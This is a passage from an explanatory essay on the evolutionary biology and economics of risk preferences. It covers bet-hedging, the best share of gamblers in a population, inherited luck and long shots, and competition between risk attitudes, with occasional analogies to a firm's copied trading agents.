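*On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (Robatto and Szentes, 2017) models a population in which births and deaths happen continuously and there are two kinds of shared risk. Environmental variation changes the rates of birth and death, while a natural disaster makes the population drop suddenly. In this model, selection favours less tolerance of disasters than of independent risk, but the same attitude to environmental variation as to independent risk. This result seems at first to contradict Robson.

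Suppose a shared coin flip determines each year whether a population grows at a continuous rate of 50% or shrinks at 10%. One year of each multiplies the population by e^0.5 × e^−0.1 = e^0.4, the same as two years of steady growth at 20%, the average of the two rates. The variation does not slow growth relative to that average. We can also describe the same gamble as multiplying the population by about 1.65 or 0.90. These factors average 1.28, while a year of steady growth at 20% multiplies the population by only 1.22, so the variation now appears to slow growth.

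As Robson and Samuelson explain, the two models agree about which gamble grows faster but compare it with different safe alternatives. One uses the average growth rate and the other uses the average growth factor. The average growth factor is the relevant comparison for bets, because a bet settles at once and its odds are stated in money won or lost. A total loss on a shared coin is also much closer to a disaster than to a change in the birth rate. The result of Robatto and Szentes therefore does not support over-betting on a shared coin.

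Robson and Samuelson also show that the distinction between shared and independent risk returns, even for birth rates, when individuals have to reach a certain age before they reproduce. Let M be that age and λ the sum of the population's growth rate and its death rate. If fertility is constant after age M, the favoured type's aversion to shared risk in the birth rate is

ρ = λM(2 + λM) / (1 + λM)².

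This is zero when there is no delay and approaches 1 as the delay gets longer. If reproduction starts at age 15 and the birth rate is roughly that of poorer modern societies, λ is 0.048 and ρ is 0.66.

The effect of a shared risk can also depend on the age of those it affects. Robson and Samuelson study small shocks to fertility at a single age, in an environment that rarely changes. Shocks at young ages make the population grow faster than it would if fertility stayed at its average, and shocks at old ages make it grow more slowly. In a good spell, faster growth raises the proportion of young members, so extra fertility among the young reaches more of the population. In a bad spell, that proportion is smaller, so the loss affects less of the population.

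This favours mild risk seeking among the young, who would accept a slightly lower average birth rate in return for more variation. Robson and Samuelson extend the result to income and suggest that it could explain why people move out of the stock market as they get older. But the result relies on changes in a population's age structure, and agents that the firm can copy at any age would have no such structure.

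### Inherited luck and long shots

So far each copy has inherited its parent's willingness to bet but not the outcome of its parent's bets. Heller and Robson (2020), in *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving*, drop this assumption. In their example, trying a new foraging technique in a prehistoric society is a gamble, but a child who copies a parent's successful technique does not have to gamble again. A trading agent that tries an untested forecasting method takes a similar gamble if its copies inherit the method.

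In Heller and Robson's model, each agent draws a birth rate from a lottery and passes it on to its offspring. Now and then an agent draws again, independently of everyone else. Their example is a lottery with a 10% chance of a birth rate of 5% a year and a 90% chance of zero. The average is 0.5%, and without inheritance the population would grow at that rate. If agents inherit their birth rate and draw again once a century on average, their formula gives growth of 4.1% a year. Families with the high rate keep multiplying, so agents with that rate come to make up about 82% of the population.

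Heller and Robson prove that a type that takes the lottery always grows faster than the lottery's average. Its growth rate is also at least the top prize minus the rate at which agents redraw, so here it must exceed 5% − 1% = 4%, however small the chance of the top prize. If agents could choose a safe birth rate of 2% instead, the safe option would be four times better on average, but a type that takes the lottery would grow about twice as fast.

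That is risk seeking in the full sense, and the strongest case for a reckless type among these results. But Heller and Robson assume that births rise with consumption at a diminishing rate. For any given lottery, if the returns diminish fast enough, the type does better with the lottery's average consumption for certain. The favoured type is therefore cautious about most gambles but likes long shots with a very large prize. Heller and Robson suggest that this may be why people who are otherwise risk averse buy lottery tickets. A modern lottery win fits the model poorly unless the winner's descendants keep the advantage, but they argue that tastes evolve slowly and may have outlasted the conditions that favoured them. Risk seeking has no such benefit with the 0.6 coin, because each toss is independent of the last.

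Inherited luck also means that a population can again have too few independent chances. Heller and Robson describe families that either quadruple in size or die out each period, with equal odds, so the expected size of a family doubles every period. With infinitely many families, the whole population would double every period, even though each family eventually dies out. With only 1,000 families, the expected number of surviving families falls below one after ten periods, and the population eventually dies out.

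They tested how much this matters by simulating 3,000 agents in 300 families. All members of a family shared a birth rate of either 0% or 2% a year, which was redrawn for the whole family at once. The death rate was 1.4%. Agents sometimes moved to another family and took on its birth rate. The theory for an infinite population predicted growth of 0.014% a year. In typical runs where moves were rare, a couple of successful families came to make up most of the population, so one bad draw hit nearly everyone, and the population died out after growing for a couple of thousand years. When there was one move for every four family redraws, the largest family never held more than about 10% of the population, and growth stayed close to the prediction. The moves spread the members of successful families over many separate draws, much as dividing the pool does for the all-in copies.

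## When a spread of risk attitudes grows fastest

Agents that all bet on one coin can limit their losses by each staking less, but some choices are all-or-nothing. An animal either migrates before the winter or stays, and a trading agent either switches to an untested forecasting method or keeps its old one. Heller and Nehama study such choices. In each round, every agent chooses either a safe option, which gives it μ offspring for certain, or a risky one, which gives it a random number y that is the same for all agents who choose it. A population can still divide its members between the two options.

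### Splitting a population over one coin

A population grows fastest, by Robson's formula, when its mixture of choices maximises the expected logarithm of its average number of offspring. Suppose the safe option gives 2 offspring and the gamble gives 1 or 5 with equal probability. If a share α of the agents gamble, the average number of offspring is 2 + 3α when the gamble succeeds and 2 − α when it fails.

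If everyone plays safe, the population doubles every round. If everyone gambles, it typically grows by a factor of 2.24 per round, the geometric mean of 1 in a bad round and 5 in a good one. Growth is fastest when two thirds of the population gambles and the rest plays safe. The population then grows by a factor of 4 in a good round and 4/3 in a bad one, with a geometric mean of 2.31. After 100 rounds, this split population is typically about 25 times as large as one in which everyone gambles.

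The contrast is sharper when agents choose between a gamble that pays 4 or 0.25 and a safe payoff of 1. Agents with identical attitudes all make the same choice, and both choices have a long-run growth factor of 1, so a uniform population doesn't grow in the long run. If half the agents gamble and half play safe, the population multiplies by 2.5 or 0.625 each round, for a geometric mean of 1.25. After 20 rounds, the split population has typically grown 87-fold.

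One half is also the Kelly stake for this gamble, the fraction a lone bettor with divisible wealth would risk. A population of indivisible agents grows just as fast when half of its members take the gamble, even though each gambler risks everything it has, twice the Kelly stake.

### The best share of gamblers

Heller and Nehama's first theorem gives the best share for any gamble, and its proof takes only a few lines. When a share α gambles, the population multiplies by αy + (1−α)μ in one round. Its log growth is therefore

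g(α) = E[ln(αy + (1−α)μ)],

where E stands for the average over the possible values of y. The slope of this curve is

g′(α) = E[(y − μ) / (αy + (1−α)μ)].

The second derivative is minus the average of the square of the same fraction. This is negative for any real gamble, so the curve bends downwards everywhere and has a single highest point between α = 0 and α = 1. The slopes at the two ends show where that point lies.

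At α = 0, the slope is E[y]/μ − 1. If the gamble's arithmetic mean is no higher than the safe payoff μ, the curve never rises, and nobody should gamble. At α = 1, the slope is 1 − μE[1/y]. If the safe payoff is no higher than the gamble's harmonic mean, 1/E[1/y], the curve never falls, and everybody should gamble. If the safe payoff lies between the two means, the curve rises and then falls, so the population grows fastest when some agents gamble and others do not.

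For a gamble with a high payoff h and a low payoff l, setting the slope to zero gives

α* = μ(E[y] − μ) / ((h − μ)(μ − l)).

For a risky payoff of 1 or 5 against a safe payoff of 2, this is 2 × 1 / (3 × 1) = 2/3. The expression matches Thorp's formula for the Kelly stake when gains and losses are measured as fractions of the safe payoff.

At the best share of gamblers, gamblers and safe players do equally well on average relative to the population. With two thirds gambling in Robson's case, a gambler leaves 5/4 of the population's average in a good round and 3/4 in a bad one, while a safe player leaves 1/2 in a good round and 3/2 in a bad one. Both average 1. If more than two thirds gambled, the safe players would do better by this measure.

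A population might therefore reach the right split if each agent tries to maximise its offspring relative to everyone else's. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) describes a model by the economist Philip Curry in which agents with this aim come to dominate. Heller and Nehama object that such agents would need to know what the rest of the population was choosing, which they consider implausible for most of our evolutionary past.

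Each agent could also randomise, gambling with probability α*. The population would grow just as fast, but the agents would have to prefer a random draw between the two options to either option alone. An agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers such a draw, because the draw's expected utility lies between those of the two options.

### The attitudes that produce that share

A population of ordinary utility maximisers can reach the best split if its members differ in how cautious they are. The share who gamble is then the share whose certainty equivalent for the gamble exceeds μ. The first theorem gives the best share for every μ, so it determines the whole distribution of certainty equivalents, and this result is the second theorem.

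For the 4-or-0.25 gamble, the shares and growth factors are as follows.

| Safe payoff | Best share of gamblers | Share of gamblers if ρ is spread evenly from 0 to 2 | Growth factor if all have log utility | Growth factor at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 94% | 1.000 | 1.002 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.000 | 1.250 |
| 1.5 | 30% | 28% | 1.500 | 1.591 |
| 2 | 7% | 6% | 2.000 | 2.004 |

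The best share of agents to gamble falls from 50% to 30% as the safe payoff rises from 1 to 1.5, so a fifth of the agents must value the gamble at between 1 and 1.5. All the agents should value it at between 0.47, its harmonic mean, and 2.125, its arithmetic mean, because everybody should gamble when the safe payoff is below that range and nobody should when it is above.

The same reasoning applies to every gamble, so the agents in the optimal population range from risk neutral to ρ = 2. A spread helps most when the safe payoff is close to the gamble's geometric mean, where agents with log utility are almost indifferent but would still all make the same choice. Near either end of the range of safe payoffs, almost all agents should make the same choice, so a spread helps little.

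No single ρ fits the choices of the agents in the middle across all gambles. For example, the median agent prefers a sure 3 to a gamble that pays 1.5 three times in four and 20 otherwise, which it values at 2.54. But if a fair coin first decides whether the agent gets the option it picked or a separate gamble paying 10 or 15 at equal odds, it prefers to pick the risky option, valuing the whole package at 6.19, against 6.04 with the sure 3. Expected utility theory rules out this kind of reversal, because the added gamble is the same whichever option the agent picks.

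The theorem determines how many agents gamble, but not which ones. Each agent could keep the same place in the ranking from boldest to most cautious for life, or draw a new risk attitude before every choice. The population would grow equally fast either way, so no particular agent has to be persistently bold for growth to be optimal.

### How close an even spread comes

Because the exact optimum is complicated, Heller and Nehama tested simpler populations on 10.7 million simulated choices. They fixed the safe payoff at 1 and drew the chance of winning and the low payoff each uniformly between 0 and 1. The high payoff was 1 divided by a third number drawn the same way, so it was occasionally very large. The best possible growth factor was about 1.43 per round.

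| Population | Growth factor lost against the optimum |
|---|---|
| All always gamble | 30.2% |
| All always play safe | 29.8% |
| All risk neutral (ρ = 0) | 7.7% |
| All with ρ = 2 | 7.6% |
| All with log utility (ρ = 1) | 2.1% |
| ρ spread evenly from 0 to 2 | 0.14% |

Log utility is the best attitude for a population that can have only one. Replacing it with an even spread raises growth by about 2% a round, which makes the population about seven times larger after 100 rounds. The shape of the spread matters little as long as it centres on log utility (ρ = 1). Concentrating the spread in the middle lowers growth by 0.15% and concentrating it at both ends lowers growth by 0.29%, while skewing it towards either end lowers growth by about 0.9%. Heller and Nehama also tried thirty other ways of drawing the gambles, and populations with varied ρ still grew faster.

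They conjecture that natural selection would stop at a simple spread. The remaining gain is only 0.14%, and preferences as intricate as the median agent's might take more brainpower than that gain would justify. They have no formal model of this tradeoff. The conjecture would also be less convincing for a computer program, which could apply the exact formula with very little computation.

The 7.7% figure for risk-neutral agents makes them look safer than they are. The simulation drew the low payoff uniformly between 0 and 1, so it practically never produced a payoff of exactly zero, the total loss that would wipe out such a population.

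### Gambles that can wipe agents out

Suppose the gamble pays 3 or 0 at equal odds and the safe option pays 1. The formula gives a best share of gamblers of 1 × 0.5 / (2 × 1), or 25%. The population multiplies by 1.5 after a win and by 0.75 after a loss, for a growth factor of 1.061. It would stay the same size if everyone played safe and would die out at the first loss if everyone gambled.

So the fastest-growing population contains agents that accept a 50% chance of total loss. In a population of 1,000, 250 agents take this risk, and half the time none of them leaves offspring. Bold agents can then reappear in the next round only if the survivors' offspring include some, which requires one type to produce the whole spread.

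With ρ spread evenly from 0 to 2, slightly fewer agents gamble. An agent with ρ below 1 values the toss at 3 × 0.5^(1/(1−ρ)), which is above 1 if ρ is below 0.37. About 18% of the agents are in this range, and the growth factor is 1.057. Nearly all of these gamblers are risk averse in the textbook sense, meaning that they value the toss at less than its average payoff of 1.5. An agent with ρ = 0.3, for example, values the toss at 1.11 and still takes it.

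These agents are reckless in the sense that each over-bets, staking everything on a toss where the Kelly stake is 25%, but not in the sense that any would buy a ticket that loses money on average. The boldest agent is risk neutral, and the agents closest to it in risk attitude behave almost the same way.

The exact optimum also limits how many agents can risk ruin at once. When the low payoff is zero and the chance of winning is p, the best share is (ph − μ)/(h − μ), which is always less than p. So fewer than 1% of agents should take a gamble that wipes them out 99 times in 100, however large the prize. Applying the same formulas to rarer and larger prizes, with a safe payoff of 1, shows that an even spread of ρ has no such limit.

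| Gamble | Best share of gamblers | Growth factor at the best share | Share if ρ is spread evenly | Growth factor if ρ is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 3, otherwise 0 | 25% | 1.061 | 18% | 1.057 |
| 10% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 9.1% | 1.155 | 25% | 1.068 |
| 1% chance of 1,000, otherwise 0 | 0.9% | 1.014 | 17% | 0.879 |

In the last row, every agent with ρ below one third gambles, because the average payoff of 10 is far above the safe payoff. In 99 rounds out of 100, the population loses a sixth of its members. Over the long run it shrinks by 12% a round, while a population with log utility refuses the gamble and keeps its size. Long shots like this were rare in the simulation, which drew the probability of winning uniformly. The 0.14% loss is an average over the simulated gambles, so an even spread could lose much more where rare jackpots and total losses were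 common.

### Divisible stakes, several coins and separate risks

A population with a spread of risk attitudes has an advantage only if each agent must put all its wealth into one option. If agents could stake part of their wealth, a population in which everyone had log utility would grow just as fast.

The advantage of a spread of attitudes also depends on everyone facing the same gamble, which Heller and Nehama acknowledge as a limitation. They note that if several gambles have the same odds but independent outcomes, the gamblers should divide themselves equally among them, and the average of the gambles can replace the single risky option. Suppose the 4-or-0.25 gamble runs on two independent coins, with half of the gamblers on each. Against a safe payoff of 1, the best share of gamblers rises from 50% with one coin to 84% with two. With three coins, the harmonic mean of the average payoff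 is 1.09, higher than the safe payoff, so everyone should gamble. The population then grows by a factor of 1.70 a round, and a spread of attitudes adds nothing. Differences in risk attitude are therefore most valuable when one source of risk dominates.

The three-coin result holds only if the agents judge the gamble by the average over all three coins. An agent with ρ = 2 that looked only at its own coin would still value it at 0.47 and play safe. For fully independent risks, Heller and Nehama assume that every agent is risk neutral. Suppose each agent can choose between its own 4-or-0.25 coin and a safe payoff of 1.5. Everyone should gamble, and the population would then grow by a factor of 2.125. If the agents applied their varied values of ρ to these coins, only 28% would gamble and the growth factor would fall to 1.67. The optimal agents therefore need different attitudes to shared and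 independent risk, and a way of telling the two apart.

People seem to make the distinction, though only slightly. Robson and Robalino report experiments by Oprea and Robalino in which subjects stacked up to 50 boxes before a laser fired at a random height. Subjects earned money for every box if the laser missed their stack and nothing if it hit. A risk-neutral subject would stack 25 boxes, but subjects playing alone stacked 19.5 on average.

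Subjects took less risk when their choice also set the stacks of 30 other people facing the same laser. To test whether they were reluctant to gamble with other people's money, the experimenters ran another version in which the others had chosen their own stacks, so the subject's decision affected nobody else. Subjects again took less risk than when alone. The effect disappeared when the experimenters hung the subject's stack from the ceiling, so that the subject tended to win when the others lost.

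The change fits the direction of the theory but is tiny. When the subject's choice also set the others' stacks, the change was equivalent to a rise in ρ from about 0.26 to 0.27, whereas Heller and Nehama's even spread has an average ρ of 1 for a shared gamble. The weak response is not strong evidence against the theory, however, because thirty strangers in a laboratory are a very small part of anyone's population.

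The timing of luck and whether offspring inherit it also matter. In Robatto and Szentes's continuous-time model, a population would gain nothing by splitting to hedge against varying birth rates. Heller and Nehama's model draws each outcome afresh, so it leaves out the inherited luck that favours long shots in Heller and Robson's model. The result that the optimal spread contains no risk seekers therefore holds only when offspring do not inherit their parents' luck.

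### Small populations and slow changes

The two theorems identify the population that grows fastest but do not model how selection would produce it. They also assume a population too large to die out by chance. *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis, 2026) simulates selection in a population whose size is capped, usually at 100 individuals.

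The environment switched at random between good and harsh spells. Individuals took either a fast form, which multiplied quickly in good spells and died quickly in harsh ones, or a slow form, which reproduced a fifth as fast and died a tenth as fast. Each individual inherited a probability that its offspring would take the fast form, and a rare mutation replaced this probability with a random one.

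Growth was highest when about 80% of offspring took the fast form, and extinction was rarest when almost none did. The mix that evolved fell between the two. As the limit on population size rose, the evolved mix moved towards the one that maximised growth, because extinction became much rarer while the growth rate hardly changed. By analogy, a small population facing the 3-or-0 toss might do better with fewer than 25% of its members gambling.

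Small populations can also favour risk-takers. In *Navigating Uncertainty*, Calvo, Muñoz and Galla (2024) calculated the chance that a single mutant would take over a population of fixed size. The residents' payoff was constant, while the mutant's depended on which of two conditions prevailed. A mutant with a higher average payoff than the residents usually did best with steadier payoffs, but one with a lower average could sometimes improve its chances with more variable payoffs, even if these reduced its average further.

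That worked when conditions changed slowly. During a long favourable spell, the mutant's descendants can replace all the residents, leaving no rivals to take advantage of a later bad spell. This cannot happen in Heller and Nehama's model, because it measures a type's success by its growth over an endless series of rounds. The mutant's payoffs are not numbers of offspring, and Calvo and colleagues caution that variable payoffs need not mean equally variable reproduction. Their result still shows that risk seekers can take over a population small enough for one lucky run to determine which type survives.

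### Evidence from human choices

Heller and Nehama compare their prediction with two studies of people. Chiappori and Paiella (2008), in *Relative Risk Aversion Is Constant*, followed individuals over time and found that the share of their financial wealth held in risky assets barely changed as they became richer or poorer. People with a constant ρ would behave this way.

The second study, *Demography of Risk Aversion* (Halek and Eisenhauer, 2001), used data from the US Health and Retirement Study. By Heller and Nehama's reading, about 80% of the people in it had a ρ between 0 and 2. The study also found that a person's attitude can depend on the kind of risk, so a single number per person is a simplification. Self-employed people were more averse than employees to pure risks, which can only bring a loss, but the two groups did not differ over speculative risks, which can also bring a gain.

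Other estimates fit an even spread of ρ from 0 to 2 less well. *Risk Aversion and Wealth* (Paravisini and Rappoport) reports a median ρ of 1.62 and a mean of 2.85 among investors on a person-to-person lending platform. Half of these investors were above 1.62, compared with 19% in the even spread, and the high mean implies that some were far above 2. Their risk aversion also rose when the value of their housing fell, which contradicts a constant ρ. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) combines 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and corrects for the tendency of journals to publish larger ones. The corrected mean was 1 in economics, which matches the even spread, but between 2 and 7 in finance.

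Another difficulty is that the theory concerns offspring, while the data concern money. Heller and Nehama suggest that if extra consumption brings extra offspring at a diminishing rate, the predicted range of ρ for consumption will shift upwards, which would help to explain the high estimates. This does not hold under the power rule used earlier, where offspring are proportional to food^β and the range runs from 1 − β to 1 + β. If offspring rise with the square root of consumption, the range is 0.5 to 1.5. Its top is then lower, which makes the investors with high ρ harder to explain.

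Surveys of this kind would also give the same results whether one type produced the full range of attitudes or many types each passed on their own attitude, because they record how attitudes vary among people at one time, not how parents pass them on.

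## What must be inherited for the spread to persist

A spread of risk attitudes lasts only if parents pass on the spread itself. In the population that Heller and Nehama study, every agent has the same genes, and those genes produce different degrees of risk aversion in different agents. A bold agent's offspring are therefore no bolder, on average, than a cautious agent's. The optimal spread, from risk neutral to ρ = 2, is the spread within this one type, so it does not describe competition among bold, moderate and cautious types whose offspring copy their parent's attitude exactly.

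### One good round and one bad round

Suppose 100 agents choose between a safe payoff of 1 and the gamble that pays 4 or 0.25. Half of them gamble and half play safe. One coin flip per round decides the result for every gambler. The table shows a good round and then a bad one, with the gamblers first in each sum.

| | Start | After the good round | After the bad round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamblers and safe players breed true | 50 + 50 = 100 | 200 + 50 = 250 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
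| One type splits its members afresh | 50 + 50 = 100 | 200 + 50 = 250, then split 125 + 125 | 31.25 + 125 = 156.25 |

Both populations reach 250 after the good round. If the agents breed true, 200 of the 250 are then gamblers, so the bad round affects 80% of the population and reduces it to the original 100. The type that splits its members afresh has only 125 gamblers in the bad round and ends with 156.25, a growth factor of 1.5625 over the two rounds, or 1.25 a round. Reversing the order gives the same final totals, because after a bad round only 12.5 of the 62.5 true-breeding agents are gamblers who can profit from the good one.

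After two good rounds in a row, the agents that breed true would be ahead, at 850 against 625 for those that don't. Over many independent rounds, though, about half are good and half bad, and the growth factor of true-breeding gamblers settles at 1, the same as for safe players. In the long run, a mixture of true-breeding types grows only as fast as its fastest-growing type.

The mixture also becomes lopsided. After W good rounds and L bad ones, there are 4^(W−L) gamblers for every safe player. After 100 rounds, there is a 76% chance that one type outnumbers the other by at least 256 to 1.

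An investor with money in two countries can solve this problem by moving some of it between them every year. Cooper (2013), in *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping*, points out that a population has no obvious way to do the same. Selection changes the proportions in one season, and ordinary inheritance carries the changed proportions into the next. Some models, such as the one in *Bet-hedging strategies in expanding populations*, avoid this difficulty by assuming that the share of each form stays constant. The trading firm could also rebalance from outside by resetting the numbers of bold and cautious agents every month. The spread would then last even if every agent bred true, but only while the firm kept intervening.

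An observer could tell the two kinds of inheritance apart by what happens after a good round. If agents pass on their own attitudes, the share of bold agents jumps from 50% to 80%. If a single inherited type produces the full range of attitudes, the share returns to 50% in the next generation, and bold and cautious parents have equally varied offspring.

### Competition between attitudes that breed true

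Heller and Nehama's simulation shows how fast a spread would collapse over a varied series of gambles. A population of risk-neutral agents grew by a factor of 1.3152 a round, and one with log utility by 1.3949. In their model, an agent's number of offspring does not depend on how common its type is, so each type would keep its own growth rate if the two lived side by side.

The risk-neutral type therefore shrinks relative to the log type by a typical factor of 1.3152/1.3949 = 0.943 a round. After 50 rounds, 0.943^50 is about 0.05. If the two types started in equal numbers, there would typically be one risk-neutral agent for every 19 with log utility. The type with ρ = 2 does almost as badly, falling to about 6% of the log type's numbers. After 100 rounds, the risk-neutral and ρ = 2 types are each down to about 0.3% of the log type's numbers.

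Types with ρ closer to 1 would last longer but would still lose to the log-utility type, which always picks the option with the higher geometric mean. A population that starts with an even spread of true-breeding attitudes grows at nearly the best possible rate in its first round, but then loses the variety that made this possible.

The log type wins only against other types whose offspring inherit their parent's risk attitude. A type that produces the even spread of attitudes in every generation grows by a factor of 1.4232 a round. The ratio of the log type's size to that type's typically falls to 37% of its starting value after 50 rounds and 13% after 100. Risk-neutral agents can therefore persist under shared risk as members of a varied type, even though a type of only risk-neutral agents would nearly vanish.

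When offspring inherit their parent's strategy unchanged and luck averages out, variety also disappears, but different strategies survive. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* describes a contest between 15 strategies inherited this way, each combining one of three attitudes to risk with one of five ways of perceiving probabilities. Each strategy reproduced according to its expected reward. Across 10,000 simulated environments of 100 generations each, only two strategies avoided extinction, one risk-neutral and one risk-seeking, both with accurate perception of probabilities.

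The risk-seeking strategy did best when agents chose very noisily. It seems to have gained more from choosing accurately than from taking risks. A risk-seeking valuation exaggerates the difference between large and small rewards, so noise is less likely to reverse a choice.

### How one type can produce variety

The simplest method is for each member to choose at random. Cooper and R. H. Kaplan proposed this in 1982 under the name "adaptive coin-flipping". Cooper illustrates it with rabbits in a place where snow covers the ground in half of all winters. White rabbits triple in snowy winters and hold steady in the others, while dark rabbits do the reverse. Over five winters of each kind, an all-white or all-dark population grows 243-fold and an evenly mixed one grows 1,024-fold.

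In Cooper's account, the genes set only the probability of each colour, and some chance event during development determines each rabbit's colour. The rabbit doesn't need to forecast the winter or know anything about other rabbits. Selection produces the right probability over many generations, because types with a worse one grow more slowly.

Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, turn this idea into a general model. Each individual chooses option a with probability f and option b otherwise, and its offspring inherit f exactly. The probability breeds true, but the choices do not. Suppose a leaves 3 offspring in 60% of rounds and none in the rest, while b leaves 3 offspring exactly when a leaves none. A type that always chooses a has the most offspring on average and dies out in the first bad round. A type with probability f has log growth of

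0.6 ln(3f) + 0.4 ln(3(1 − f)),

which is highest at f = 0.6. That type grows by a factor of 1.53 a round, and a type that chooses evenly grows by 1.50. Brennan and Lo prove that the type with the best f outgrows every other type exponentially fast.

The best f here equals the probability that choice a succeeds, a pattern called probability matching. It would still be 0.6 if a left 30 offspring instead of 3, because that change only adds a constant to log growth. Matching is exact only because the wrong choice leaves no offspring. When safe players leave 2 offspring and gamblers leave 1 or 5 with equal probability, the best share of gamblers is two thirds rather than one half.

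Brennan and Lo also give a test for whether a type should randomise. The best type mixes options a and b if two ratios, the offspring from a divided by the offspring from b and the reverse, both average more than 1 across the possible states. When one option is safe, this is the same as the earlier condition that the safe payoff lies between the gamble's harmonic and arithmetic means.

A single inherited f works when the same choice keeps recurring, as it does for the rabbits. An agent that meets a new gamble every round needs a new probability each time, and must know the odds and payoffs to calculate it. With Heller and Nehama's spread of attitudes, each agent still needs to know the odds and payoffs, but it can then choose by its own ρ without randomising. It doesn't need to know what other agents are doing, but it must recognise whether the risk is shared.

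A type that works this way must be able to produce different agents from the same genes, and fruit flies provide evidence that this is possible. In *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*, Maloney, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured the tendency to turn left or right in ten strains of genetically near-identical flies. They tested the flies in a Y-shaped maze three times a week for three weeks. Flies within a strain had different turning preferences from the start of adulthood, and these preferences also drifted from day to day. Strains differed in how much their flies varied at the start and in how much they drifted, and these two differences were independent of each other.

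A fly strain can therefore pass on how much its members vary, even though its genes do not determine which way each fly turns. A preference for turning left is very different from an attitude to risk, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show that bold and cautious animals arise this way.

Maloney and colleagues also work out how often individuals should change their behaviour during their own lives. In a simple version of their model, the environment switches between two states, and an organism survives only if its behaviour matches the current state. They prove that the population grows fastest when the share of its members that switch behaviour equals the probability that the environment changes. If a fair coin decides the state in every round, half should switch, which has the same effect as dividing the population afresh between the two behaviours. If the state changes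 in only one round in ten, one member in ten should switch.

In the fuller version of the model, newborns draw their preferences around the long-term average of the environment, whatever their parents preferred. But the arithmetic of the simple version would also apply if offspring sometimes switched away from their parents' behaviour. Resembling their parents closely would help offspring when conditions tend to persist, because the last round helps to predict the next. Perfect resemblance would still be fatal, because nobody would have the right behaviour once conditions changed.

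### Agents that care about relative success

A population of identical agents can also split if, as in Curry's model, each agent tries to maximise its share of the next generation. Grafen (1999), in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, explains why selection would reward this aim. One offspring in a population of ten adds 10% to the population, while 1,000 offspring in a population of a million add 0.1%. The single offspring will therefore affect the make-up of later generations far more than the 1,000 will.

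Grafen builds on a 1995 model by the biologist John McNamara, who proved that a population's mixture of choices is optimal if and only if

Σ π_s · (mutant's average offspring in state s) / (residents' average offspring in state s) ≤ 1

for every possible mutant, meaning a rare new type. As before, π_s is the probability of the shared state s. The sum is the mutant's expected relative success.

At the best split, an agent with this aim is indifferent between gambling and playing safe, so the aim does not determine which agents gamble.

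This method requires the most information, since each agent also has to know how many others are about to gamble. Okasha thinks that tracking relative success is probably impossible for most organisms, and that evolution may have had to produce creatures that care about their absolute number of offspring instead. A ranking of last month's results would not be enough for a trading agent, because the others may choose differently this month.

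### Are the bold members sacrificed?

Cooper describes coin-flipping as a form of altruism. In one version of his example, dark rabbits merely double in snowless winters, and the best mixture is three white rabbits to every dark one. A white rabbit leaves 2 offspring on average and a dark one 1.5. Cooper calls the dark rabbits "the losers of a forced gamble", which they take for the good of the population.

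Grafen's answer is to measure each rabbit's offspring as a share of the population instead of counting them. When three quarters of the rabbits are white, the population multiplies by 2.5 in a snowy winter and by 1.25 in a snowless one. A white rabbit leaves 1.2 times the population's average number of offspring in a snowy winter and 0.8 times in a snowless one, while a dark rabbit leaves 0.4 times and 1.6 times. These multiples average exactly 1 for both colors. Dark rabbits do best in snowless winters, when the population grows least, so each of their offspring then makes up a larger share of it.

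The same holds for agents that risk ruin. Suppose the gamble pays 3 or 0 and a quarter of the population takes it. A gambler leaves twice the population's average number of descendants if the gamble wins and none if it loses. A safe player leaves two thirds of the average if the gamble wins and four thirds if it loses. For both types, the ratio to the population's average is again 1 on average, even though the gamblers leave no descendants half the time.

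Cooper and Grafen disagree about what counts as doing well, but both conclude that a selfish mutant could not take over. Chance assigns the colours, so every rabbit starts with the same prospects.

Grafen also shows that the variety can exist between families rather than within each one. In his example, offspring suited to wet conditions die in dry ones, and offspring suited to dry conditions die in wet ones. A parent can divide its effort evenly between the two kinds, or it can toss its own coin to decide which one kind to produce. In a very large population both methods produce the same overall mixture, so selection favours neither, even though a parent that produces only one kind has a one in two chance of leaving no survivors.

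### When a bold or cautious mutant can invade

When payoffs do not depend on what others choose, a mutant type takes over in the long run only if it grows faster than the residents. If the residents split evenly over the 4-or-0.25 gamble, the size of a mutant type that always gambles, relative to theirs, is multiplied by 1.6 in a good round and 0.4 in a bad one. These factors average 1, so its expected relative success equals the residents'. But one good round and one bad round together multiply its relative size by 0.64, so it typically loses 20% a round and falls to about 1% of its starting relative size after 20 rounds. A mutant type that always plays safe typically shrinks just as fast, because its factors are 0.4 in a good round and 1.6 in a bad one.

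Residents with a poor mixture are easier to replace. If 80% of them gamble, they grow by a factor of 1.17 a round, and a more cautious type with 70% gamblers takes over because it grows by a factor of 1.21. A type that always plays safe would fail because its growth factor is 1. More caution therefore helps a mutant here only if it brings the mixture closer to one half.

A wholly cautious mutant can replace the residents when their spread is poorly suited to the gambles they face. For example, in the earlier gamble, which has a 1% chance of 1,000 and a 99% chance of losing everything, a log-utility mutant would eventually replace a type with an even spread of ρ.

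A mutant that always gambles wins when the risks are independent. If every agent tosses its own 4-or-0.25 coin, this type grows by a factor of 2.125 a round, while a type that splits evenly between gambling and playing safe grows by a factor of only 1.56.

Whether selection reaches the best mixture also depends on which mutants appear. McNamara's result assumes that whenever two types are possible, mutation can also produce every random mixture of them. Grafen calls this assumption untrue but often reasonable. If it fails, a population of true-breeding types could settle on log utility and stay there, because there would be no type with varied offspring to replace it. For selection to spread risk attitudes among a firm's trading agents, at least one variant would need to give its copies different attitudes, for example through a system prompt that has each copy draw its ρ at random.

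A mutant with a lower growth rate can still get ahead over a short contest. The type that always takes the shared 4-or-0.25 gamble has a 17% chance of being ahead of the evenly split residents after ten rounds, which requires at least seven good rounds. The chance falls below 1% after 50 rounds.

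## Markets in which prices and saving respond to who is winning

In a market, an agent's payoff from a bet depends on how much money others have put on it, unlike in the contests so far. When the agents that favour an asset get richer, they push up its price, and later buyers earn less from it. Agents also differ in how much of their wealth they reinvest rather than spend, which can matter more than how well they invest.

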